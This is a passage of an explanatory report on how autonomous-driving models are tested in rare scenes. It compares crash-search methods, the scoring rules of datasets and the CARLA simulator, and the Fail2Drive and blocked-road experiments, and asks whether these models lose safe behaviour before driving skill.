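A search that finds many crashes can still underestimate how often they happen. In one variant of the method, the network gathered its training data using the same behaviour it was learning. It caused more and more crashes during training, but its estimate of the crash rate was then too low.

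Feng and colleagues also put a real car, running the open-source automated driving system Autoware, on test tracks with virtual traffic around it. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, 117 tests were enough for the same precision. The researchers mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road. They left weather and temporary road changes for later work, so their crash rates don't cover flares, closed streets or stopped school buses.

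In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous events are so rare among the vast number of possible situations that most data contain almost no information about them. They consider "long tail" a misleading description of this problem, because the shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

Their central result is that when dangerous events are rare, a neural network has to learn from noisy estimates. At each step, training uses a sample of the data to estimate how to adjust the network. Suppose that dangerous events make up a share $P(B)$ of the data and that ordinary events contribute nothing to the estimate on average. Under a further simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least $1/P(B)$ times what it would be if only the dangerous events counted. For events that make up a millionth of the data, that factor is a million. The problem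 gets worse as the car gets safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

The condition about ordinary events is reasonable for learning to cause or avoid a particular kind of crash, but not for learning to drive in general, because a car can learn a great deal about keeping to its lane from ordinary data. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect ordinary skills to develop faster than safe responses to rare dangers, though it is a claim about training, not a measurement of any car.

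### A search on commercial software

Researchers had mostly tested these searches on simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of the searches to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work and employs some of the researchers.

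In the main scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The search adds errors to the truck's estimate of where it is, without changing what the other vehicle does. The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a crash. The second trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of errors. It then keeps the 30% of runs with the closest approaches, retrains the model on them, and repeats.

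| | Plain simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | Not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Even after 2,000 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.15% (the 95% confidence bound from the rule of three), so the searches added information. A textbook model of a human driver crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, which suggests that we can learn little about commercial software from searches on such simple models.

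Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but with much less plausible errors, because of how it scores runs. A run loses points for each injected error, with more lost for less likely errors. A run without a collision loses another 5,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the vehicles at their closest. The errors in an average run took away only about 2,900 points, so causing a crash with very unlikely errors scored better than not causing one. The method also tends to repeat a single pattern, so its 94.6% may represent a few weaknesses found hundreds of times, and the diffusion model's nine collisions are probably the better guide to real risk.

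Warner and colleagues classed four of those nine as unavoidable because stopping in time would have taken harder braking than the truck could manage. But the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while another common warning sign, a short time to collision, appeared 2.24 seconds before. An earlier response might have prevented some of the four.

### What long-tail datasets reward

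In tests on datasets of recorded scenes, a driving model receives the camera images and the car's recent movement, and outputs a path for the next five seconds. No car drives that path, so the result depends on the dataset's scoring method.

In Waymo's dataset, raters scored three possible paths for each scene. They started at 10 and subtracted two points for a danger, a late reaction or a broken law, and one point for needless braking or inefficient driving. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if it follows that path closely. The score drops the farther the model's path moves away from it, but never below 4.

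This scale measures sensible driving in general, so it can't separate safety from competence. Two cases of needless braking lower the score as much as one near miss. Because the minimum score is 4, the scale also can't distinguish the worst failures from milder ones. In one scene, the model's path scored 4 for turning right when all the rated paths turned left. A path into a pedestrian would get the same score if it was far from every rated path.

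The test scenes may also contain part of the answer. Raters picked a moment when the recorded car had already started to respond, and the model receives the car's past movement. If the car was already braking, a model could continue braking without recognising the hazard. Xu and colleagues note a related problem in the older nuScenes dataset, where extending the car's past motion gives good results without any camera images.

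KITScenes LongTail, a German dataset that Wagner and colleagues released in March 2026, contains 1,000 scenes of nine seconds each. Some show rare events, such as accidents and road closures. Others, such as driving at night and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, are not rare on real roads but count as long-tail because the nuScenes dataset has few of them. Each scene has three reference paths, and the score for a model's path depends on which one it most resembles.

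| Planned path | Score |
|---|---|
| Like the expert driver's | 10 |
| Right manoeuvre, about 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| Reasonable, but ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Resembles none of the reference paths | 3.5 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 |

Any path in the first four rows can lose up to two points for jerky or winding driving. The low end of the scale puts safety first. Some scenes deliberately include an instruction that the car can't carry out, such as overtaking when there is oncoming traffic. These scenes can test whether a model abandons the instruction when it should.

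Most of the reasoning models averaged around 4 points, which Wagner and colleagues interpret as a typical path that was safe but ignored the instruction. The medians suggest that the typical path may not have been safe. In a comparison of seven driving models, five had a median of 3.5 and two had 2.5. A path that matches none of the scene's three references scores 3.5, or 2.5 with one comfort penalty. Such a path may break traffic rules, as the researchers point out, and could even hit something if none of the references showed that crash.

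Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and a car's driving score in a simulator. That is stronger than the 0.45 (ignoring the sign) for plain distance from the expert's path, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the driving score. The datasets are useful for comparing how models plan in real rare scenes, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if those models drove.

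### Impossible scenes and unknown frequencies

An unconstrained search for crashes will find scenes in which no driver could avoid one. In one scene that Feng and colleagues generated by maximising crashes, three vehicles closed in on the car from different sides until it crashed. Such a crash may not be evidence of poor skill or disregard for safety, although more careful driving might have left the car more room. Researchers can avoid this problem by building scenes they know to be passable or blocked.

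The probability $P(x)$ is harder to get right. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out that driving data often contain only typical behaviour, so in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* they estimated rare behaviour from a model of how people make decisions. Other researchers collect more data. The University of Michigan's simulations use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time of AV* (2023). But a sensor at one intersection may not record a single fire scene in a year. If drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low.

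Warner and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by assuming errors at least as large as a sensor's specification would allow, instead of measuring real ones. They modeled the error at each moment as independent of the one before, but real perception errors often persist, as when Uber's system misjudged the same pedestrian for several seconds. Suppose a sensor places a vehicle too far to the left by more than one standard deviation 16% of the time. The chance of ten such errors in a row is about one in 100 million if they are independent, but close to 16% if an error tends to last. A search that assumes independence could therefore give a fairly common fault a probability near zero.

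Simulated road users will make the automated car look safer than it is if they brake too readily for it, and more dangerous than it is if they never make room for it. Liu and Feng warn that such inaccuracies can mislead developers about what to fix.

Staff at a carmaker share these worries. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to rate 12 questions about testing. They gave one of the two highest ratings, 4.4 out of 5, to the question of how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete, and 4.2 to the question of how to show that a simulation is credible.

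### Searches that look only for collisions

Song and colleagues also reviewed 16 papers on methods for testing end-to-end driving systems. All 16 methods generate critical scenarios, and most of these scenarios are dangerous. The clearest exception to the focus on danger is STCLocker, which searches for situations where several automated cars block one another and none can move.

This preference matters for any comparison of safety with competence. If the score measures only nearness to a crash, every failure that the search finds will be a safety failure. A car that waits forever behind a parked van gets a perfect score, so the search moves away from scenes that would reveal this failure of competence. A developer who looked only at the results would conclude that rare scenes reduce safety but not competence, even if needless stops had increased as much as safety failures. In *Lamarck's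 Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about training, where scenes chosen for their collision rate may bias a car towards worst cases.

A collision search also misses safety failures that seldom hurt anyone, such as driving past flares or a school bus's stop arm. A search could find these only if it scored broken rules as well as near misses. To compare them fairly with failures of competence, researchers would have to run an equally long search for needless stops on roads the car could have used.

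## How much do driving models lose when only the rare element changes?

A search for collisions won't find needless stops, but a fixed set of test scenes can include places where the car should keep driving. Fail2Drive, the simulator test by Gerstenecker and colleagues, has such scenes among its 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic. On one, the car meets a standard scene from the CARLA simulator or no special scene at all. The other route changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a pig or blocking the road with hay bales. The gap between a model's results on the two routes measures how much that one change hurts its performance.

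Most tests in CARLA can't measure this loss because they reuse scenes and objects from the models' training. A model can do well on them by repeating what it learned. Fail2Drive adds 17 kinds of rare scene, and its rules forbid training on them. Its routes average 219 metres and contain one scene each, so it is usually clear which scene caused a failure.

The scenes fall into four groups by what the car should do. In one group, it has to act in a way its training hardly covered, such as waiting at a blocked road. In the other three, it has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, or ignore a distraction.

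### Driving score and success rate

Fail2Drive marks each model in two ways. The driving score is an average over $n$ routes:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_j p_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a stop sign gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 48.

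The success rate is the share of routes that a car finishes in time with no counted infraction. Neither it nor the driving score, which averages the scores from all routes, shows whether a car was unsafe or merely stuck. Suppose a car drives ten routes and eight go perfectly, scoring 100 each. On the ninth it clips a hay bale but finishes, which scores 65. On the tenth it stops halfway for no reason and never moves again, which scores 50. Its success rate is 80% and its driving score is 91.5. If it had clipped a hay bale on the tenth route instead of stopping, its success rate would still be 80% and its driving score would be 93.

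On long routes, multiplying the penalties means that stopping early can raise a car's score. A car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of a route scores 7.8 if it drives to the end, but 14.4 if it stops after two-fifths. CARLA's organisers found that teams had learned to end their runs early for this reason, and they changed the formula in March 2025. Fail2Drive's short routes offer little opportunity for this tactic.

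The driving score may also penalize a car for sensibly slowing down in a strange scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that CARLA's own rules include a penalty for slow driving in the driving score, while Bench2Drive, a widely used set of CARLA routes, reports speed separately. Gerstenecker and colleagues follow Bench2Drive's method, but their figures suggest that some such penalty remained. Their reference driver succeeded on 97.0% of ordinary routes but had a driving score of 95.6. If every successful route had scored 100, the average would have been at least 97.0. A penalty must therefore have lowered the score on some successful routes, most likely the one for slow driving.

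### Results for the seven models

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, with three runs of each route. Four drove the ordinary routes reasonably well. The last row of the table shows the reference driver, a rule-based program that knows the true state of the simulation.

| Model | What it receives | Success rate, ordinary → rare | Driving score, ordinary → rare |
|---|---|---|---|
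| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% (−19.8%) | 74.1 → 67.1 (−9.4%) |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% → 55.0% (−30.6%) | 82.6 → 71.7 (−13.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser | 78.5% → 61.1% (−22.2%) | 83.3 → 75.4 (−9.5%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects | 85.0% → 58.0% (−31.8%) | 87.8 → 73.3 (−16.5%) |
| Reference driver | True state of the simulation | 97.0% → 95.3% (−1.8%) | 95.6 → 94.0 (−1.7%) |

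Across all seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% and the driving score by about 8.6%, both in relative terms. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points.

The other three models, TCP, UniAD and Orion, lower these averages because they succeeded on only 36 to 52% of the ordinary routes and so had less to lose. UniAD even did better at steering round unfamiliar obstacles than round familiar ones, but both scores were low, at about 13 and 7 out of 100. The four stronger models lost 26% of their success rate and 12% of their driving score. Newer models start higher but still decline. For example, BridgeDrive drops from 95.0% to 75.0% in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

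With 100 routes in each half, chance does not easily explain drops of 14 to 27 points. The models' ranking on the rare routes is much less certain because the four stronger models are within about six points of each other.

### Why the success rate fell further than the driving score

Success falls more than the driving score largely because of how the two are calculated, so the gap doesn't prove that safety fails before competence. Success requires a drive without infractions, while the driving score also gives credit for progress. A single collision lowers a route's success from 100 to 0, but might lower its driving score only from 100 to 60.

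The four stronger models fit this account. Each model's driving score fell by about half as many points as its success rate, as it would if every additional failed route scored about 50 and other penalties stayed the same. The two measures may therefore reflect the same failures on different scales.

A driving score of about 50 can result from different kinds of failure. A car gets 50 if it hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route, or if it stops halfway without hitting anything. The score can also be higher for a car that pushes through a blockage than for one that stops, as it was in Bulat and colleagues' runs at a closed road.

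Route completion would separate these cases, but Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report it. They considered it a poor indicator of robustness because the routes are short and "nearly always finishable". If the cars did finish nearly every route, then most of the failures were infractions, and the results would support safety-specific fragility. However, a car can still get stuck on a finishable route, so the published figures don't show whether most failures were infractions.

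### Losses by type of scene

For the four groups of scenes, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two marks in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 \times \text{driving score} \times \text{success rate}}{\text{driving score} + \text{success rate}}.$$

The harmonic mean is zero whenever the success rate is zero, whatever the driving score. A model that finished every route but had one minor collision on each would get a combined score of 0.

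The table shows averages for the four stronger models. The ordinary-route scores are calculated from the published rare-route scores and the percentage changes.

| What the car has to do | Ordinary routes | Rare routes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave in a new way | 85.5 | 39.4 | 53.6% |
| Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | 61.7 | 40.8 | 33.6% |
| Slow down for something ahead | 82.3 | 76.4 | 7.2% |
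| Ignore a distraction | 90.8 | 86.4 | 4.4% |

### Blocked roads and people in the lane

The largest losses came where the car needed a new behaviour. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the full width of the road, and the simulator removes them after 60 seconds. A car that stops and waits can still finish the route. PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5%, the largest drop of the four models. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it didn't stop reliably either.

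A harder version puts a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall has a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, so none completed a run successfully. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. The photograph could fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also has a laser sensor that measures distance, and it still didn't react to the wall.

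In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. The car should follow slowly or overtake with enough room. The models often came too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of runs, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It had planned to slow down, but its written output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The models had learned to follow vehicles, and this skill didn't transfer well to people on foot.

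The 53.6% is hard to interpret because the ordinary route in each of these pairs is an empty road. The rare route therefore adds a whole task as well as something unfamiliar. The group's remaining scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses while the car passes roadworks, uses the same roadworks without the pedestrian as its baseline. Some of the loss would probably occur even if the added task were common. A cleaner test would compare hay bales across the road with a queue of ordinary cars across it.

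### Obstacles to steer round

The pairs with obstacles are better matched, because the car has to steer around something on both routes and only the object or its position changes. The models already had trouble with the familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar objects placed freely in the lane, three models scored between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ scored 23.

Removing objects from a construction site shows which ones the models were reacting to. TransFuser++ scored 33 at the standard site and 0 after the researchers removed the main warning sign. SimLingo's score fell less, from 76 to 56. PlanT scored 100 at the standard site and 0 without the traffic cones, even though the large warning sign still stood in its lane and PlanT received the sign's exact position.

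The same three researchers, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), had found PlanT's dependence on cones several months earlier in *PlanT 2.0*. They moved the construction site into the opposite lane, and the model still planned a path round it as if it were straight ahead. When they placed the car unusually close to an obstacle, PlanT didn't turn more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. They attribute this to the training data, which came from a rule-based expert that changed lanes in nearly the same way every time.

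The models sometimes avoided a collision even when they misperceived the scene. When a parked car stood at an odd angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted its bounding box at the angle parked cars usually have in CARLA. In some of these cases, the model's car still got past because the manoeuvre it had learned for a normally parked car left enough room. A correct outcome in a rare scene is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the scene.

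### Slowing down and carrying on

The models coped much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar. These pairs are also fairly well matched. For example, an animal replaces a pedestrian, or the car in front brakes without brake lights.

Some weaknesses remained. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded better to animals with long legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to draw its pedestrian box around the animal's legs. SimLingo and PlanT had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. In CARLA's standard scenes only emergency vehicles do this, so the models had probably learned to yield to that type of vehicle instead of to any vehicle on a collision course.

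One apparent safety failure was mostly due to how CARLA scores stopping position. When the researchers put stickers or snow on stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% of runs to 33%. The model still recognised the signs and stopped, but it stopped farther back from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation. A human examiner might also mark the car down for stopping in the wrong place.

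Scenes with distractions caused the smallest losses, and HiP-AD improved slightly. PlanT did worst, because it swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line and a construction site beside the road, neither of which was in its way. PlanT and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on average. The slower driving may be harmless, but an unnecessary swerve can cause a collision with another vehicle.

### Is perception to blame?

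PlanT is given the exact positions of objects, so it can't fail to detect a hay bale. Its combined score still fell 25.0%, the largest overall loss, so perception can't be the whole cause. Exact positions helped PlanT on the ordinary routes, where it had the highest success rate of the learned models, but its 58.0% success rate on the rare routes was close to the other models' results.

The breakdown by group is more informative than this total. PlanT scored 86.6 for slowing down on the rare routes, the best of all seven models, but only about 36 for steering round obstacles and 37 for new behaviour. Good information about objects seems to help a model that already has a suitable response, but it doesn't supply a response that the model never learned in training. The training scenes included only obstacles that a car could get past.

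There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on PlanT's last place. PlanT started with a higher score than the other models, so its score had more room to fall. Gerstenecker and colleagues also knew PlanT's weaknesses when they designed Fail2Drive, and the altered construction sites test the dependence on cones that they had already found. Scenes designed by someone else might have lowered PlanT's score less and the camera-based models' scores more.

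Almost 40% of PlanT's training data came from Town13, the simulated map that Fail2Drive uses. This may have raised PlanT's scores overall, but it is unlikely to explain the loss, since training on these roads should help on both routes of a pair.

### Which behaviour proved more fragile?

Slowing down for an unfamiliar hazard transferred far better than steering round an obstacle, which takes more skill. This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because if safe behaviour in general were more fragile than driving skill, slowing down should be among the first things to fail.

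Steering round an obstacle tests safety as well as competence, though. A car that can't find a way round can still stop behind the obstacle, which delays it but harms nobody. The models often drove into the obstacle, so they lacked both the skill to pass it and the caution to stop. Yet the same models braked for many animals they had never seen. Their braking appears to depend on particular cues, such as something with legs moving into the road, rather than on whether the way ahead is clear.

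Gerstenecker and colleagues similarly argue that the models learned recurring patterns in CARLA, such as changing lanes at a construction sign, without learning what an obstacle is. In an unfamiliar scene, the models usually fell back on following the lane, which keeps a car moving whether or not it is safe. The car therefore drives the empty road almost perfectly and then fails to stop where the road is blocked. This looks like a weakness specific to safety, but following an empty road for 219 metres requires very little competence. The results show that the models lacked a general rule for when to stop, and they give little reason to think that the models had such a rule but progress overrode it.

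### How far the results reach

Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to real roads. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, so a model might recognise a real hay bale but not a simulated one, or the reverse. The models are also small ones from research groups. Ling and colleagues count at least 39 million trainable parameters in TransFuser++ and about 97 million in HiP-AD, and training PlanT took about six hours on two graphics cards. Fail2Drive doesn't test the systems used by robotaxi companies, which have far more varied data and combine learned models with hand-written rules and remote assistance.

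Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the reference driver's hand-written rules to handle the new scenes, while the learned models faced them without preparation. The reference driver's loss of only 1.8% therefore doesn't show that hand-written rules cope better with rare scenes. The reference driver is there to check that a competent car could complete the routes. It did so in about 95% of runs on the rare half, so impossible scenes can't be the main cause of the models' losses.

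The result for each kind of scene rests on only about six pairs, since the 100 pairs are spread over 17 kinds. The overall average also depends on the mix of scenes. The combined score would have fallen by about 7% in a test with only animals, altered stop signs and similar hazards, and by more than 50% in one with only blocked roads and people in the lane. Estimating the loss for an actual city would require weighting each kind of scene by how often cars meet it there.

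## Do driving models stop when they cannot get through?

In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that driving models often fail to stop when hay bales or walls block the road, but they compared each blocked road only with an empty one. Bulat and colleagues close the road in small steps. This lets them compare the width at which a model stops trying to get through with the width at which it can no longer get through without touching anything. They call the result a failure-boundary profile. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

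In the main test, two cars are parked on opposite sides of a road in CARLA. The researchers vary the gap between them across 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero, and keep the rest of the scene the same. The model's car is 1.84 metres wide. With an allowance for mirrors and a safety margin on each side, the researchers classify any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. Eight of the widths are passable and four are blocked.

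Gerstenecker and colleagues sent the reference driver through the space. Measuring the space is more reliable, because the reference driver can crash even when there is room to pass. In another of Bulat and colleagues' tests, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres free, and the reference driver hit it in all 36 runs.

Each model drives every width three times, with different random traffic. Two rates then describe its behaviour at a width $x$:

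$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr(\text{attempts the passage}), \qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr(\text{gets through without contact}).$$

The first is the commitment rate, and the second is the clean-pass rate, which the paper calls "competence" though it covers only this one manoeuvre. The failure boundary of each rate is the width at which it crosses one half. The difference between the rates, $P_{\text{go}} - P_{\text{clean}}$, shows where a model keeps attempting passages it can't complete cleanly. A large difference may only mean clumsy steering if the width is passable, but every attempt at a blocked width is a mistake.

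### Scoring the decision

To sum up a model in one number, Bulat and colleagues define decision accuracy as

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{clean passes}}{\text{runs at passable widths}} + \frac{\text{stops}}{\text{runs at blocked widths}}\right).$$

Two hypothetical models each have 24 runs at passable widths and 12 at blocked ones. The first never stops and gets through cleanly 18 times, so it scores ½(18/24 + 0/12), or 0.375. The second stops more readily. It gets through cleanly only 16 times but stops in all 12 runs at blocked widths, so it scores ½(16/24 + 12/12), or about 0.83.

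A model that never moves scores 0.5, because it is right at every blocked width and wrong at every passable one. A model that drives perfectly through every passable width but crashes at every blocked one also scores 0.5. The measure penalizes a needless stop as much as a scraped door, although only the scrape does damage. The two halves of the formula are therefore more informative separately than averaged.

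### Two parked cars

The table gives results for the parked cars and for two tests with oncoming traffic. Decision accuracy is the average over all three tests.

| Model | Stops at blocked widths (12 runs) | Average driving score there | Waits for oncoming traffic (29 cases) | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 12 | 37.8 | 13 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 | 0 | 0.56 |
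| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 3 | 0.26 |

SimLingo and BridgeDrive kept driving at every gap width, including the one where the parked cars left no space. Both touched the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs, and BridgeDrive pushed one car as far as 55 metres.

TFv6 did much better. It attempted gaps as narrow as about 2.82 metres and got through cleanly down to about 2.84, so it seldom tried a gap it couldn't manage. Because the same two cars were there at every width, TFv6 must have used something that changed with the space between them, not merely their presence.

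That judgement didn't extend to other obstacles. In a second corridor, street barriers and a vending machine narrowed the road to widths between 3.06 and 2.32 metres, all of them passable. TFv6 attempted every width and began to scrape the barriers below about 2.69 metres. At 2.5 metres, it would usually stop for parked cars but usually drive into barriers. TransFuser++ is similarly inconsistent. It always stopped for the parked cars, but in Fail2Drive it didn't stop reliably for trucks and hay bales and never stopped for a wall.

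PlanT was given the parked cars' exact positions. Bulat and colleagues tested three saved versions of it, and the table shows the first. The third got through cleanly in every passable run of all three tests but never stopped or waited when it should have, so its decision accuracy is exactly 0.5. This fits safety-specific fragility well, since the model drove faultlessly wherever driving on was right. The failure isn't necessarily a priority error, in which progress overrides a learned stopping response, because PlanT may never have learned one.

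There is some evidence that TransFuser++ steers towards its goal even when something is in the way. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model follows a route, which it receives as one target point at a time. When the target was in the neighbouring lane or inside an obstacle, the model steered hard towards it regardless of the surrounding traffic and obstacles. This happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility is an unlikely cause. The behaviour resembles a priority error more than PlanT's failures do, although the part of the network that steers may not use information about an obstacle even when it is clearly visible in the image.

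### Why hitting the cars can score higher

SimLingo's average driving score at the blocked widths was 52.2, the highest of any model, while the models that always stopped scored about 38 to 41. This can happen because CARLA multiplies the score by 0.60 when a car hits a vehicle, but ends the route when a car stands still for 180 seconds, so the stopped car gets credit only for the distance it has covered.

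Suppose the blockage is 40% of the way along the route. A car that stops there scores 40. A car that hits one parked car and then finishes scores 60, but one that hits both scores 36. In general, pushing through with $k$ collisions beats stopping after a fraction $f$ of the route when

$$0.6^k > f.$$

If the same blockage stood 70% of the way along the route, stopping would score 70, more than any collision would. So whether stopping scores higher than colliding depends on where the test's designers put the obstacle. The formula may also explain why BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1 while making the same bad decision as SimLingo, although other penalties could have contributed.

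Averaging the three tests does not remove the distortion. TransFuser++ stopped for the parked cars every time and BridgeDrive never did, yet TransFuser++ had the lowest average driving score of any model, 59.5, compared with BridgeDrive's 71.8.

### Waiting for a gap in traffic

A car has to stay stopped at a closed road, but when turning left across oncoming traffic it only has to wait for a large enough gap. Bulat and colleagues tested such left turns at a junction with traffic lights and a single oncoming lane, varying the speed of the oncoming cars in one test and the spacing between them in the other.

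The researchers could measure a gap in traffic only after the cars had driven, so they classified each case from the recordings. They took the typical time between one car's arrival and the next, subtracted the time a car spends in the crossing area, and compared the remainder with the time the turning car needs. From a standstill it needs about two seconds, so with a half-second margin, a gap of about 2.5 seconds or more is "usable". If the gap is long enough only for a car that is already rolling, they exclude the case from decision accuracy. If it is shorter still, they count waiting as the correct decision.

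Each model faced 29 cases that called for waiting. The reference driver waited in 13, TFv6 in six and BridgeDrive in three. The other four learned models never waited.

Stopping for a blockage therefore doesn't carry over to waiting for a gap. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD stopped for the parked cars in 23 of their 24 blocked runs, but waited at none of the 58 short gaps. BridgeDrive waited three times but never stopped for the parked cars. A model that stops or waits in one test may have learned only to respond to a particular scene, such as two cars close together ahead, rather than to wait in general.

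The traffic tests are weaker evidence about restraint than the closed road, because a "wait" label means only that a gap falls short of a rule, not that it is physically impossible to pass, as the closed road is. The reference driver crossed cleanly in every usable gap, so its decision accuracy of 0.79 on one test and 0.68 on the other means that it waited in about 58% and 36% of the cases labelled "wait". Bulat and colleagues report that in the test that varied speed, the driver went only where it could get through, so some of the gaps labelled too short must have been crossable with good timing.

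The learned models also lacked that timing. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo hit oncoming cars at easy gaps as well as hard ones, and HiP-AD failed to cross cleanly in any of the six usable gaps in the test that varied spacing. These failures look like a general lack of competence, because the models did badly at both halves of the task. But a driver with poor timing can compensate by waiting longer, and the models did not. All of them went at every usable gap, and most also went at every short one.

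TFv6 may have learned its modest caution from the rule-based expert it imitates. Such an expert can pass very close to other cars because it is given their exact speeds, which a network must estimate from cameras, laser and radar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed the expert so that it brakes near visible hazards and slows down at night and in heavy rain. When turning across traffic, the changed expert also treats oncoming cars as larger than they are, so it leaves more room. These changes could explain the six waits, but no experiment has tested TFv6 at this junction with and without them. According to Bulat and colleagues, BridgeDrive also learned from a rule-based expert, and it still drove into the parked cars.

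### Stopping when the road is open

Some of the models that stopped at blocked roads also stopped where they could have driven on. TFv6 stopped in eight of its 24 runs in which the gap between the parked cars was wide enough to drive through. A gap of 2.5 metres leaves about 33 centimetres on each side of the car, and a careful human driver might stop there too.

TFv6's behaviour in a cluttered scene is harder to defend. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine and two waste bins beside an otherwise open road, then moved them further into the lane between runs. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some with nothing in its lane. It got through cleanly every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. In another test, they placed 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about eight metres of road free. TFv6 passed 12 of them every time, but stopped in two of three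 runs for each of the other two, the vending machine and a plastic chair. Four stops in 42 runs are too few to establish that these objects caused them, but together with the results from the cluttered scene, they suggest that TFv6 sometimes stops because of how a scene looks, regardless of how much space there is.

When only the vending machine stuck out into the lane, TransFuser++ stopped in 25 of 36 runs and got through cleanly in eight. This slightly weakens the evidence from its perfect record at the parked cars, because a model that often stops at obstacles will also stop at impassable ones. But width also made a difference at the parked cars, where TransFuser++ attempted most passages wider than about 2.67 metres, so a general tendency to stop doesn't fully explain the record.

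The driving score was again a poor measure of behaviour. Bulat and colleagues compared four drivers in the vending machine scenario. TransFuser++ was the only one that ever got past without hitting the machine, yet it had the lowest score, 50.8. The reference driver had the highest, 63.5.

### How much the simulator adds

CARLA doesn't always produce the same result from the same starting conditions, as the two different scores from Bulat and colleagues' repeated scenario showed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) traces much of this variation to collisions and heavy load on the computer. A model that stops in front of an obstacle avoids the collision, so its scores are more repeatable than those of a model that pushes through.

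The traffic can vary too. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA can't place a pedestrian where another already stands, so a run may contain fewer pedestrians than the tester specified. More repetitions would average out such differences, but they take a long time because CARLA tends to run slower than real time. Bulat and colleagues needed roughly 220 hours on one graphics processor to test all seven drivers.

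They respond by counting every run as a separate draw and reporting how much each result might vary by chance, which can be a lot with only 12 runs. A model that stops 12 times out of 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 22%, by the same 95% rule used for clean road records. The difference between 12 stops and none is far too large to be chance. The difference between the reference driver's 13 waits and TFv6's six is less certain, because two drivers equally likely to wait would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time.

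The choice of labels has a limited effect on the results. The widest gap labelled as blocked, at 2.07 metres, is wider than the car, and PlanT got through it cleanly three times. Bulat and colleagues recalculated decision accuracy with that width counted as passable, and separately with traffic margins from zero to one second. The reference driver stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, while only the models in between changed places.

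### The warehouse robot

All of these tests compare models that differ in design and training as well as in skill and restraint. The warehouse robot that drove into blocked gaps after extra training allows a comparison within a single model.

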